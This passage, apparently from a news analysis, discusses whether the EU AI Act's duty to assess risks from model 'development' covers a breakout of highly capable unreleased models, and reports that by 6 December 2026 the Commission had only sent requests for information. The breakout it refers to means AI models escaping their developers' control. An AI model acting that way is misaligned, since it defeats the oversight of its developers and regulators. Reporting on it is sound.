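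The Commission's better argument may be that the Act also requires providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks arising from their "development". It would be odd if that duty did not cover a breakout, which is one of the main risks of developing such a model. But if the models had not been released, the companies could reply that they were not yet providers of those models under the Act.

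The Commission had not opened a formal investigation by 6 December 2026. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. Bloomberg's sources expected proceedings to begin that month or in January.
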